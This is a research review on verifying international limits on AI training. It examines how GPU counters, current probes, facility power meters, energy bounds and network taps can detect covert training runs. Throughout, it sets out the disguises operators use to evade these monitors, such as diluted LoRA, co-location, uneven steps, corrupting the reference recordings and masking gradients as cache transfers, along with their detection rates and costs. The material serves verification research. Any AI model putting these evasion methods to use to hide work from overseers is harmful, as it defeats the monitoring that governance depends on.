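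Rahman and Tajdari describe the white-box round as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. That description fits a cloud provider, which can keep its detector secret from its customers. Two states that distrust each other would probably each insist on inspecting the detector before accepting its output. The operator would then know how it works from the start, and the white-box results would describe the normal case.

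Rahman and Tajdari did not measure how much each disguise slowed training. They argue that dilution and idle time would be uneconomic for the largest training runs, and they leave the size of the penalty for white-box evaders to future work. They also built every disguise in PyTorch, a standard software framework for AI. An evader who wrote custom programs for the GPU might have more options.

### A current probe and four disguises

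Gargiulo and Kulp measured both detection and cost, but only on a single H200. They ran inference and three ordinary kinds of training on each of 17 open-weight language models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, added 25 non-AI workloads, and collected 930 five-second recordings. Their detector uses two random forests. The first separates AI from other workloads, and the second separates training from inference. The 30 features describe the shape of the current, mainly how its fluctuations are spread over frequencies, and exclude its absolute size.

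The detector put 97 per cent of the recordings of models left out of its training data into the right one of the three classes. Accuracy was still 94.6 per cent after Gargiulo and Kulp thinned the data to about 38,000 readings a second, so a much cheaper recorder might do almost as well. The inference recordings contained only forward passes over a prompt, as in prefill. This makes the test harder, because a training step also begins with a forward pass, but the recordings leave out decode, which takes up much of the time on a real server.

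They then added 680 recordings of four disguises. The table shows detection by a detector trained only on genuine work, detection in a held-out-strategy test, and the training speed lost compared with ordinary full fine-tuning of the same model. The last row repeats diluted LoRA with the added rule that checks for an optimizer update.

| What the disguise changes | Caught by a detector trained on genuine work | Caught in the held-out-strategy test | Training speed lost |
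|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks up the optimizer update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttles the work | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Dilutes full fine-tuning with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Dilutes LoRA with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |
| Dilutes LoRA, with the added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 34–69% |

The detection ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals for the average over the 17 models, so the 48–88 per cent range for diluted LoRA does not show the results for the best and worst models. The speed-loss ranges run from the lowest to the highest loss among four models.

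Breaking up the optimizer update cut training speed by between a quarter and a half, and the detector caught it every time. Diluted LoRA was a better option for the evader. At the highest loss of speed, 69 per cent, an evader needs about 3.3 times as many GPU-hours for the same number of training tokens. The loss would be larger compared with ordinary LoRA, which normally runs much faster than full fine-tuning. The disguise also limits how much of the model the evader can change. An agreement aimed only at training large models from scratch could tolerate some hidden LoRA, but one that also covered fine-tuning could not.

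The overhead of diluted LoRA fell from 69 per cent on the smallest of the four models, with 4 billion parameters, to 34 per cent on the largest, with 21 billion. The overhead of breaking up the update also fell. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and the largest has a different architecture from the others, but it would be unwise to assume that a frontier developer would face the 69 per cent overhead.

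Diluted LoRA is hard to catch because the features summarise a whole five-second window, and the optimizer update takes up a tiny part of it. The added rule looks for the dip in current during the update. Because an idle GPU also draws little current, the rule also checks that the dip has the low-frequency content typical of an update. This raised detection to between 98 and 100 per cent in the held-out-strategy test.

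That result is weaker evidence than the other held-out rates. Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule with diluted LoRA in mind and report its benefit only for diluted LoRA, so it has not been tested on an unfamiliar disguise. They also did not test it against an evader who knows about it. The rule produced some extra false alarms when they set its threshold on part of the recordings and tested it on the rest.

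They also reversed the test, training the detector on all four disguises but leaving out one of the 17 models. It then caught 86 to 100 per cent of diluted LoRA without the added rule, so an unfamiliar disguise reduced detection more than an unfamiliar model did.

### Diluted LoRA seen through both channels

Diluted LoRA was the hardest disguise to detect in both studies. The counters detected 42.6 per cent of it, and the probe detected 48–88 per cent before the added rule. These figures do not prove that the probe is the better instrument, because the studies used different models, hardware and recording lengths, and Rahman and Tajdari's evader had studied the classifier, unlike the one Gargiulo and Kulp simulated.

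No published study has measured the same diluted LoRA run with both instruments, but their separate detection rates allow a rough estimate of how many runs a verifier would catch by raising the alarm whenever either detector does. The counters miss 57.4 per cent of the runs and the probe misses 12–52 per cent. If the misses were independent, both would miss about 7–30 per cent, so the pair would catch about 70–93 per cent. If every run that escaped the probe also escaped the counters, the pair would catch only the 48–88 per cent that the probe catches alone. These estimates combine rates from different datasets and leave out the extra false alarms from using two detectors.

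The lower range is probably more accurate. Both detectors summarise whole windows, and the disguise works by making training a small part of each window, so a run diluted enough to escape one detector is likely to escape the other. But the probe responds to changes within milliseconds, while the counters include memory use and temperature, which change over many seconds, so some runs could leave traces in only one instrument's data.

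The added rule raised detection by the probe alone to at least 98 per cent, above the best case for combining the two original detectors. Against this disguise, looking for a particular event in one channel helped more than adding a second channel would have. The comparison is biased towards the rule, because Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule after seeing the disguise. A verifier that combined two detectors that each average over the whole window could still miss an event that the probe or a similar instrument records clearly.

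### Learning only the declared work

Kimpson avoided the problem of unfamiliar disguises by not training his detector on disguises. The operator declares which workloads the GPU will run, the verifier records them, and the detector flags anything that differs from the recordings. Scher and Thiergart had described this approach, but Kimpson found no earlier study that tested it with signals measured outside the chip.

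He used an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a reading as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the rest. He trained it on recordings of decode, prefill and idling on one H200, all with a model of 168 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. He then set the alarm threshold so that 5 per cent of a separate set of recordings of declared work exceeded it.

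The 23.4 hours of recordings also included five kinds of disguised training. Some alternated training with inference, and some ran both at the same time on the same GPU, which Kimpson calls co-location. Others changed the timing of training steps or lowered the chip's power limit. The detector flagged every five-second window of co-location and at least 99.9 per cent of the windows in each of the other groups. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of the decode windows and 0.1 per cent of the idle ones. Kimpson does not report how much the disguises slowed training.

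Kimpson also ran the detector as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm when three of five consecutive overlapping windows looked unusual. It caught all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds. The shortest episode lasted about five seconds. The 188 include 47 episodes that began when the alarm was already on.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours and decoding for only about 28 minutes. No false alarm occurred during decoding, though that period was too short to rule out as many as six an hour. A conventional forest, trained on labelled examples from the same GPU, also caught all 188 episodes and every window of co-location. The main advantage of Kimpson's approach in these tests was therefore that it needed no examples of training.

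The detector's margin was thin. The lowest-scoring co-location window scored 0.658, against a threshold of 0.629. Kimpson had set the threshold from only two recordings, and resampling them could raise it to as much as 0.641. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68 and training between 0.66 and 0.71, so the ranges overlapped slightly, at the first window of each decode run. None of the disguises adapted to the detector, and none was diluted LoRA. An adaptive evader would have tried to close the margin, and the study provides no evidence of how difficult that would be.

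An alarm also gives the verifier less information than one from a classifier trained to recognise training. It shows only that the operator has departed from the declaration, and the verifier would then have to investigate. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time when the GPU ran undeclared non-AI work, and it flagged every window of a run that carried out the steps of training but discarded each update.

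### When the recordings of declared work are wrong

The detector depends on the recordings it learned from, and Kimpson showed that errors in them can be obvious or invisible. When he left out idling and prefill, the monitor was in alarm 99.97 per cent of the time the GPU was idle. Such a monitor is useless, but the verifier would notice the problem immediately and could add the missing recordings.

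An operator who secretly trains while the verifier records the declared work can make the detector fail without any visible sign. The detector treats the training as normal if it is in the recordings the detector learns from. Training in the recordings used to set the threshold pushes the threshold up. Because 5 per cent of those recordings score above the threshold, it is enough for about 5 per cent of them to contain training to raise the threshold into the range of scores that disguised training produces. In Kimpson's test, the detector then completely missed the hardest co-location run and raised fewer false alarms on declared work.

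The verifier can test the detector with a positive control, running known training and checking that the detector flags it. Kimpson found that this exposes some faults but not the raised threshold. Ordinary training looks so different from declared work that the detector still flagged more than 99.6 per cent of ordinary training after it could no longer detect the disguised run, so the control has to resemble disguised training. He also recommends that the verifier witness the recordings and spread them over several days, because when they all came from a single day, the detector wrongly flagged 29 per cent of decode from other days.

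The same weakness could affect a combined system. A verifier might record power, network traffic and counters in a single session and use that session as the reference for all three. An operator who secretly trained during it would corrupt every reference without tampering with any instrument. Separate sessions at times the operator could not predict would reduce this risk.

Kimpson also checked whether a detector built on one laboratory's recordings works on another's. He downloaded the recordings that Gargiulo and Kulp had published and fitted two versions of their detector, one to the genuine recordings alone and one to the disguised recordings as well. His versions were imperfect copies, with 91 per cent accuracy on the original recordings instead of 97 per cent. On his own recordings, both flagged all ordinary training and no decode. They differed on the harder cases:

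| Kimpson's recordings | Flagged by the version without disguises | Flagged by the version with disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Declared prefill | 2.4% | 100% |
| Hardest co-location run | 0% | 100% |
| The other two co-location runs | 100% | 100% |

The version trained on disguises caught all the hidden training, but it also flagged every window of legitimate prefill. This is probably because diluted training consists largely of prefill-like inference, which the forest learned to associate with training. The high published detection rates may therefore hide false alarms that appear only when the detector is run on someone else's permitted work. Adding instruments would not fix this for a verifier that raised the alarm whenever any channel did, because a single detector like this one would constantly flag a prefill server.

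*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, fitted a one-class detector to power readings from a single GPU. The detector learned from training runs of Llama language models instead of permitted work, and it recognised training of another family, Qwen, as similar. Inference and the training of an image classifier were clearly less similar, while training of BERT, an older kind of language model, fell near the detector's boundary. The abstract reports no tests of disguised training. This type of detector seems poorly suited to catching an evader, who only has to make training look unlike the known examples, whereas Kimpson's approach requires the evader to imitate specific declared work.

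### Measurements that do not rely on the chip's reports

Rahman plans a follow-up with physical sensors because an evader could feed the detector false counter readings (*Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*).

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) assumes that both the GPU and its host computer may report false information. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle with fresh random data and measures how long the correct answer takes. If other work is competing for the same parts of the chip, the answer comes late. Three of the paper's four puzzles work this way. The first requires a search through many hashes, the second a long chain of calculations that cannot run in parallel, and the third large matrix multiplications, which make up most of the work in AI models.

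The fourth puzzle tests memory. The verifier fills a large part of the GPU's fast memory with random data, then at an unpredictable moment asks for an answer that requires reading all of it. An operator who has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model has to fetch it over a slower link. With 60 gigabytes of data on an H100, fetching it added more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to measure. A very large language model running beside the test caused a visible delay for the same reason.

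The three computing puzzles, which run continuously, noticeably slowed legitimate inference and used more power. The memory puzzle slowed inference very little but occupied much of the chip's memory.

Rahman and Tajdari cite this work as a study of detecting training, but Monfared and colleagues did not test that. They ran their puzzles beside language models doing inference, built no classifier to separate inference from training, and gave no error rates. A late answer shows that the GPU is busy, not what it is doing. The method could still support an agreement check. If an operator's counters showed an idle GPU, late answers would contradict them. If the operator claimed that the GPU was serving users, late answers would be expected whether or not it was also secretly training.

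### What tests on single GPUs cannot show

The two probe studies each used a single GPU, so they could not record gradient exchange, the event that is most conspicuous at a building's meter and on the network. Rahman and Tajdari ran some tests on up to eight GPUs in one machine and caught at least 99.6 per cent of the disguised runs in each family, but they did not test several machines connected by a network. The laboratory results therefore do not show how flattening the power trace affects network traffic, or vice versa.

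They also provide almost no simultaneous recordings, which a verifier would need to tell whether two channels miss the same disguised runs. The exception is Rahman and Tajdari's wall-power comparison, which they did not use for detection. The gap between 48–88 and 70–93 per cent for the probe and the counters therefore remains unresolved.

The permitted work was much simpler than that of a commercial data centre. Rahman and Tajdari list inference for many simultaneous users as a gap in their data, Gargiulo and Kulp recorded no decode, and Kimpson used a single small model. All the false-alarm rates come from these limited examples and could rise with the more varied work of a real server, as the rate for prefill did when Kimpson applied the probe detector to new recordings.

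The measured overheads may not carry over to large runs either. In a large run, a disguise that disturbs the timing on one GPU could delay thousands of others, adding more overhead than it did in the laboratory. But the overhead of two of the four disguises fell as models grew larger. Neither effect has been measured on more than one GPU.

Monitoring many GPUs at once might also help the verifier, though perhaps not if they all use the same disguise. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the counters flagged 3 per cent of permitted windows and 43 per cent of those with diluted LoRA. At those rates, about 30 of 1,000 GPUs doing permitted work would be flagged at any moment, compared with about 430 if all were running diluted LoRA and each had the same independent chance of detection. The verifier could hardly miss that difference. But in a real run all the GPUs would probably use the same disguise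 on the same model at the same time, so a version that escaped detection on one chip might escape on nearly all of them, and the count would stay close to 30.

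## Simulated tests at a data centre's power meter

A meter must cover many GPUs to record the pause for gradient exchange. Kimpson and colleagues had no readings from such a meter, so they simulated whole data centres. They generated power traces for one that trains AI and one that serves users, passed both traces through a simulated meter, and counted how often a detector could tell them apart.

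### The simulated facility

The training half of the simulation comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which studies whether AI data centres could disturb the electricity grid. In its model, each run has its own rate of between 0.5 and 1.5 steps a second, and individual steps vary in length by about 10 per cent. The range of rates reflects reports of grid oscillations near one cycle a second that investigators linked to AI data centres.

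Kimpson and colleagues added a slow drift to the cadence. One overheating chip or congested link can slow a whole run for seconds to hours. Drift makes detection harder because a test that looks for a sharp peak at one frequency misses a peak that moves.

Ko and Zhu left out inference, which they regard as small, intermittent and usually hosted elsewhere. Kimpson and colleagues therefore built their own inference model, which has a constant load at half of peak power, deliberately large random fluctuations for decode, and short pulses for prefill. In the frequency range where training cadences lie, the simulated inference load fluctuates more in total than the training load, but training concentrates its fluctuations at one frequency.

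In every simulated facility, one main job has 90 per cent of peak power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. Only the main job differs between the two cases, so the detector has to recognise a large training run among small ones. The operator knows the detector and its threshold.

### Following a cadence that drifts

The detector borrows a method from passive sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds and measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies in each piece. Each strength is then divided by the typical strength in the same piece, and the logarithm of the result is the contrast L. A path through the 36 pieces picks one frequency in each, and the detector's score is that of the best path:

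V = (1/36) × max [sum of L along the path − number of frequency steps the path moves]

A real cadence changes frequency slowly, so the best path can follow it with only small penalties. Inference also fluctuates strongly, but at unrelated frequencies from one piece to the next, so the penalties for jumping between them would outweigh the gain. In one example, the best path through inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best path without trying them all.

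Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1 per cent of permitted five-minute windows exceeded it. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the tracker caught every training window at moderate drift in the cadence and 96 per cent at the largest drift. A simpler test, which looks for one strong peak in the whole five minutes, caught 98 per cent with no drift but only 59 per cent with a little drift and 23 per cent with moderate drift.

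They also estimated how well the best possible test would do given the average frequency content of both kinds of facility. That test caught every window, and the tracker came within 4 percentage points of it. Each rate is based on 200 simulated windows of each kind, so the threshold depends on the two or three highest-scoring permitted windows and the 1 per cent figure is approximate.

The meter doesn't have to be sophisticated. Detection stayed high with two or more readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. It fell to 33 per cent at one reading a second, and to 32 per cent when each reading was averaged over a full second, however often the meter reported. Two readings a second are enough only because the simulated meter doesn't filter out fast cycles, which then appear at a lower, false frequency where the tracker can still find them. A meter that filters them out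 first, as many instruments do, would need about 3.4 readings a second. Power equipment that strongly suppressed fluctuations near the middle of the cadence range roughly halved detection.

### Eight disguises

Kimpson and colleagues then simulated eight ways of changing the main run to hide it. They measured how much extra time four of them added per trained token on a single A100. The detection figures are for the setting that worked best against the tracker.

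| What the disguise changes | Type | Windows caught by the tracker | Extra time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle time between steps | Timing | 76% | 159% |
| How far the cadence drifts | Timing | at least 97% | 356% in one setting |
| Amount of work in each step | Timing | 45%, or 27% in a second version | none |
| When each step begins | Timing | 100% | not measured |
| The average cadence | Frequency | 100% | not measured |
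| Sharpness of the change between busy and waiting phases | Waveform | 100% | not measured |
| Power drawn during gradient exchange | Waveform | 100% | upper limits only |
| Share of power used by the main run | Mixing | 100% | not measured |

The tracker caught at least 95 per cent of windows in 43 of the 46 settings. Most of the disguises worked against the simpler tests, and the tracker did better because it followed the cadence. For example, varying the work in each step hid 88 per cent of windows from the simpler tests without reducing speed.

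The mixing result offers limited reassurance because the power that the main run gave up went to the small training and fine-tuning jobs, whose power draw has its own rhythms. An operator would more naturally hide training among inference. In a separate test, three other detectors still detected every run when unrelated work took up half the load, but theory suggests that detection would become hard when other work takes up a much larger share.

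Each disguise was also tested alone. An operator could combine several, and the detection rates above do not show how the tracker would fare.

### Why uneven steps cost so much

A training step usually processes several small batches of data before the optimizer update. An operator can disguise training by varying the number of batches, which makes some steps longer than others and breaks up their regular rhythm. The GPUs never idle, so this doesn't slow processing, but the model learns less from each token.

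Kimpson and colleagues explain this with a standard approximation. The progress made by a training step with batch size B is proportional to B / (B + N), where N measures how much gradients differ from one batch to another, so progress per token is proportional to 1 / (B + N). When B is much larger than N, most of the extra tokens are wasted because they only average away noise that was already small.

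They tested two versions of the disguise, one that makes the average step about three times as long as usual and one that keeps the average the same. To measure how the disguise affects training efficiency, they trained a language model of 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens, three times for each schedule, and calculated how many tokens ordinary training would have needed to reach the same loss.

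| | Longer average step | Same average step |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows that escape the tracker | 55% | 73% |
| Extra compute to reach the same loss | 267% | 93% |
| Runs caught within one hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs caught within 24 hours | 100% | 87% |

The version that keeps the average step the same is better for the operator in both respects. Tuning the optimizer separately for ordinary and disguised training reduced its overhead only from 93 to 81 per cent.

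It's uncertain whether a frontier developer would face as large a penalty. Under the approximate formula, the penalty is smaller for developers whose batches are small compared with N. For the version with longer steps, Kimpson and colleagues calculate a penalty of 184 per cent when N equals the ordinary batch and 53 per cent when N is sixteen times as large. But the formula may underestimate the penalty, since it predicted 163 per cent for the small model and the measured figure was 267 per cent. Even a 53 per cent penalty would matter to a developer spending months on a run, though perhaps not to a state with chips to spare.

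### Watching for a whole day

Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 continuous 24-hour runs with each version of the disguise to judge whole runs instead of single windows. For each window, the verifier calculates p, the share of permitted windows that score at least as high, and converts it into an evidence value of 1 / (2√p). A window with a p of 0.01 gets a value of 5, while an ordinary window with a p of 0.5 gets 0.7. The verifier multiplies the values together as they arrive and raises the alarm when the product exceeds 1,000.

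This rule keeps the chance of ever accusing an honest operator below 0.1 per cent, however long the verifier watches, provided the windows of permitted work are independent. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of permitted work. A real facility's false alarms might cluster, for instance if the same background jobs ran for weeks, and the verifier would have to set the rule using that facility's own records.

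After a day, the test had caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. It missed 26 of the 200 runs with the same average step (13 per cent). For 25 of those, the evidence did not grow on average, so the same test would never catch them. Whether a run escaped depended largely on its cadence, which the simulation drew at random. An operator who knew the detector could choose a cadence likely to escape it, and the test would then catch less than 87 per cent of runs.

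A better score would recover some of these runs. Kimpson and colleagues tried one that adds up all possible paths instead of keeping only the best, and it raised detection in single windows from 28 to 36 per cent for the version with the same average step. They did not repeat the day-long test with this score.

### Loads that look like training

To find out how often a regular rhythm without training would cause a false alarm, Kimpson and colleagues gave a verifier more than the tracker's score. They computed eight features from each power trace and trained three detectors, which separated training from their simulated inference perfectly. They then presented five loads that were not training:

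- a program that performs every part of a training step and throws away the update
- a program that computes gradients without updating anything
- a repeating calculation unrelated to AI
- the cycle of a power controller
- inference whose requests arrive at regular intervals

All three detectors labelled each of these as training at least 97 per cent of the time. For the discarded update, this follows from the set-up, because the simulation gives it the same power trace as real training. No detector can distinguish two activities with identical traces, even with faster readings. A current probe would not help here either, because the program carries out the optimizer update before discarding it.

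An operator hiding a training run has no reason to imitate training, so the practical concern is other loads that look like it. A verifier could wrongly accuse an honest facility because of its equipment. On a single A100, the card's power management produced a cycle that repeated 0.31 to 0.45 times a second whenever the load varied, within the range the tracker searches. This cycle would matter less in a large facility, because the controllers of separate cards would probably not stay in step. The verifier could also ignore a list of known equipment cycles, but an operator who learned the list could change the training cadence to match one of them.

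Inference can also be rhythmic in real measurements. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, recorded GPU power ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs. When a server always had the same number of requests in progress, the requests started together, finished at similar times and were replaced together, so the power rose and fell once per batch. The time between batches was close to the average time needed to answer a request. With long answers, this rhythm would be too slow for the range of frequencies that the tracker searches, but with short answers it might not be. Regular cycles also produce weaker cycles at multiples of their frequency, which could fall within that range. Inference with this pattern would resemble the fifth load in the list more than the random fluctuations in the simulation.

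Neither a power controller's cycle nor a group of servers answering separate requests involves exchanging gradients. A verifier could therefore dismiss these false alarms if a second channel showed no large, regular transfers between chips during the power cycle.

### How well the simulation matches real facilities

Measurements give some support to the training half of the model. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, power variation during fine-tuning on H100 machines grew in proportion to the number of machines, from 2 to 16, as it would if the machines stayed in step. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) uses a trace recorded from a real training load, with the same slow cycles as the model. It also describes faster fluctuations during the busy phase, 5 to 30 a second, which the simulation does not reproduce. Neither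 study put an external meter on a facility that was trying to hide training.

The inference half of the simulation remains unvalidated, and the false-alarm rate depends on it. It also treats the main inference job as a single server. Many independent servers would make a training run stand out more, which would help the verifier, unless their loads rose and fell together. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) reports that an inference facility's load depends on how its GPUs move between prefill, decode and idling, and on how closely they do so together. It uses patterns learned from measured servers to build facility-level traces. Running the tracker on such traces would be an inexpensive way to check the false-alarm rate before anyone had access to a real building.

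The tracker would not find a training run whose cadence lay outside the searched range or whose chips did not train in step. Batteries large enough to flatten the load would also hide the cycle from a meter on the building's supply. The study does not show whether any disguise would also have escaped a network tap.

### How much computation a power meter can rule out

If an agreement permits small training runs, the verifier has to know how large a run is as well as detect its rhythm in the power draw. In principle, total energy use could show the size, since every calculation uses energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computation would still be possible given a power reading and the amount of work the operator declared.

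The energy a chip uses per calculation varies. On an A100, the most energy-intensive calculations used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive. Most of the difference came from the number format (how many bits the chip uses for each number), and a factor of almost two came from the data. If the verifier has to allow for energy-intensive declared work, an operator who does that work with less energy can use the difference for hidden work.

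Let h be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The hidden work, as a fraction of what the machine could do in the declared format, can then be at most the smaller of two limits:

β(h) = min [ h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + idle slack , (1 − h) × g ]

Here r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy per calculation for declared work, and r_hidden is the lowest for hidden work. The idle slack covers uncertainty about how much power the chip uses when it isn't calculating. Hidden work is also limited by time, because it has to fit into the capacity that declared work leaves free. The factor g is how much faster the chip runs in the format chosen for the hidden work.

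When the declared format is checked, the measurements give 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per declared calculation and 0.51 per hidden one. The slack is about 0.26, and g is 2. The two limits meet when declared work takes up 42 per cent of the machine, which makes β 1.16. In the worst case, the meter readings therefore cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the machine could do by running in the declared format the whole time.

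The figure of 1.16 is an upper limit, and it may be that no single schedule reaches it. To find out how much an operator could hide in practice, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of jobs on an A100, with both jobs in a pair using the same energy. One job did only declared work, on data that takes more energy to process. The other did the same amount of declared work on data that takes less energy, and filled the remaining time with hidden calculations. Every dishonest run passed the energy test, and the most that any run hid was 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The true limit for such a meter therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

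The limit falls when the verifier has more information. If the verifier reruns the declared work on trusted hardware, it can measure how much energy that work should use and no longer has to allow for data that takes more energy to process. Assuming a small difference between the two machines, β falls to 0.34. It falls to 0.071 if the hidden work must resemble one of two measured pieces of a language model. Those pieces use about five times as much energy per calculation as multiplying zeros, the hidden work that uses the least energy. Allowing only for the idle power of a chip that is already in use brings β to 0.059.

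If the result for one chip carried over to a facility of 10,000 chips, a limit of 0.34 would leave room for as much hidden work as 3,400 chips can do, and a limit of 0.059 for as much as 590 can do. Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that it carries over, because an operator can spread declared work unevenly across chips. They also tested only one GPU model and took their measurements from the chip's own energy counter, which is more precise than a meter on the power supply would be.

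The gain from rerunning declared work depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, which power meters do not record. A faster clock requires a higher voltage, which raises the energy per calculation by an estimated factor of 1.5 across the usual range. If the operator's clock speed is unknown, rerunning the work leaves β at about 1, hardly better than checking the format. No method of observing the clock is ready to deploy. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick it up, since circuits radiate at their switching frequency. The antenna would be useful even if it could not detect training, because its reading would make the power measurement more informative.

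## What network traffic reveals about training

A power meter can show that a load rises and falls in a training-like rhythm, but not whether the chips exchange anything during the pauses. A network tap records that exchange. When a training run is too large for one machine, gradients have to cross the network. Encryption hides their contents, but the tap still records which machines communicate, when, and how much they send.

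Companies that rent out clusters for training typically already collect network flow records to find faults. Their switches copy passing traffic to a storage server, and the resulting records list the start time, source, destination, size and duration of each transfer.

Encrypted traffic can reveal what a system is doing. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) examined groups of AI agents that sent encrypted requests to a language model. A classifier identified a group's task with 85 to 86 per cent accuracy, against 10 per cent by chance. Without data on message sizes and volumes, it still reached 54 to 59 per cent from the way the agents coordinated, so padding every message to the same size would not fully hide the task. The study covered traffic between customers and a service, and traffic inside a cluster may behave differently.

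GPUs in the same server communicate over NVLink, so a tap between servers records nothing from a run that fits in one server and only part of the traffic from a larger run. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2025) explain in *SkeletonHunter* that communication software routes as much traffic as it can over NVLink and uses the network only between GPUs in the same position on different servers. Baker and colleagues say the strongest versions of their proposed tap would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

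Adding up the bytes that pass through a switch is simpler than recording each flow, but much less useful. In *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster for developing language models, the totals for a switch could not be divided among the jobs sharing it. Readings taken every 60 seconds also averaged out bursts shorter than a second.

### Bursts in large training clusters

Published measurements of large training runs show the same basic pattern, in which short, heavy bursts of traffic alternate with quiet periods and the same GPUs exchange similar amounts of data at every training step.

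*Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) recorded one training step of a model with 145 billion parameters and found regularly alternating periods of data transfer and calculation. If a step processes m small batches, each GPU produces 2m similar blocks of traffic, one for each forward pass and one for each backward pass. In traces of up to 4,096 GPUs, *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026) found that all the group exchanges within a step belonged to a few recurring types. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment*, which covers training on more than 9,600 GPUs, describes heavy bursts of traffic within specific groups of GPUs.

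According to *Alibaba HPN*, a server training language models produces a few periodic flows of around 400 gigabits a second, while general cloud computing produces millions of small ones. This contrast is only partly encouraging, because a verifier has to distinguish training from AI inference, and general cloud computing is mostly websites and databases.

Liu and colleagues monitored a cloud with more than 40,000 GPUs. In a typical training job, traffic peaked at regular intervals and almost stopped in between. Readings once a second were enough to show this pattern because a training step on this cloud typically lasts about 30 seconds. Those readings averaged the peaks down to about 15 gigabits a second, although the true peaks came close to the full speed of the link. The power-meter simulations looked for rhythms of 0.5 to 1.5 steps a second, so a network tap might reveal the rhythm of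 runs too slow for that search.

The most detailed reconstruction comes from Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*. They worked out the structure of training jobs from flow records without access to the customers' code. Their software first groups the GPUs that exchange data, then merges groups that occupy the same set of machines, because the records contain no traffic from inside a machine. Next, it distinguishes two ways of dividing the work:

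- In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next GPU. The transfers between two GPUs all have the same size.
- In data parallelism, several copies of the model work on different data and exchange gradients at the end of the step. These transfers are larger and vary in size.

Long gaps between transfers separate one step from the next, and the end of the gradient exchange marks the end of a step.

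On a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, the software found 19 training jobs from one minute of records, and the users confirmed them. In five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, it correctly classified every pair of communicating GPUs from one minute of traffic. Accuracy was 96 per cent without its last correction, which relies on the fact that if one GPU exchanges gradients with a second, and the second with a third, all three belong to the same group. The timeline it reconstructed for another 1,024-GPU job differed from the job's own logs by at most 0.3 per cent.

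Jiang and colleagues did not test whether flow records can separate training from inference. Their software treats GPUs that exchange data as training a model together. That was true on the training clusters where they tested it, but in a data centre that runs both training and inference, the first stage would also group machines that exchange data to answer requests. The records also came from the platform's own switches, whereas a verifier would need a tap that the operator could not alter.

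Workloads other than language models can also produce regular bursts of traffic. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) measured NVLink traffic on a cluster that runs mostly single-GPU jobs. A neuroscience job there had a communication phase that repeated about every 17 minutes, with smaller bursts about once a minute.

### Inference also crosses the network

A model first reads the prompt, a phase called prefill, and stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache. It then uses the cache to write the answer, a phase called decode. Many services now run the two phases on separate machines because they strain different parts of the chip, so the cache has to be sent from one machine to the other. *NetKV* (2026) describes several systems that do this, including Mooncake, which serves Moonshot AI's chatbot Kimi.

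These transfers can be as large as a gradient exchange. *Lynx* (2026) gives the example of a 23.5-gigabyte cache, which takes about two seconds to send at 100 gigabits a second. At two bytes per number, that is as much data as one set of gradients for a model with about 12 billion parameters. A verifier therefore cannot rely on volume alone and has to look at the pattern of traffic.

| | Gradient exchange | Transfer from prefill to decode |
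|---|---|---|
| Partners | The same GPUs throughout the run | Often a machine chosen by current load |
| Direction | Both ways within a group | One way |
| Size | The same from step to step | Depends on the length of the text |
| Timing | Once per step, across the whole run | Whenever the service processes a prompt |
| Basis | Measurements on clusters of up to thousands of GPUs | Descriptions of how serving software works |

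*An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) reports that Mooncake and DeepSeek send the full KV cache to a decode machine at every turn of a conversation and choose that machine by load. Which machines exchange data, and how much, would therefore change constantly, unlike in training. But a bulk job that processed thousands of prompts of equal length could produce transfers of equal size at regular intervals.

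Inference with a model too large for one server may be harder to distinguish from training. The servers that share the model have to exchange data during every forward pass, so each server keeps the same partners and the transfers repeat with each token. The verifier would then have to notice that there was no backward pass or gradient exchange.

A search found no published traffic trace from a large inference service that spans several servers, so the right-hand column of the table is still only inferred from the software's design. For the same reason, the false-alarm rate of a network tap in a busy commercial data centre is unknown.

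*ARK* (2026) points out that the destination, size and start time of each cache transfer are fixed as soon as prefill ends. The operator's serving software could log these details for every request, and the verifier could compare the log with the tap's records. Large transfers missing from the log would need an explanation. No one appears to have tried this. An operator could try to log gradients as cache transfers, but it would then have to invent matching requests.

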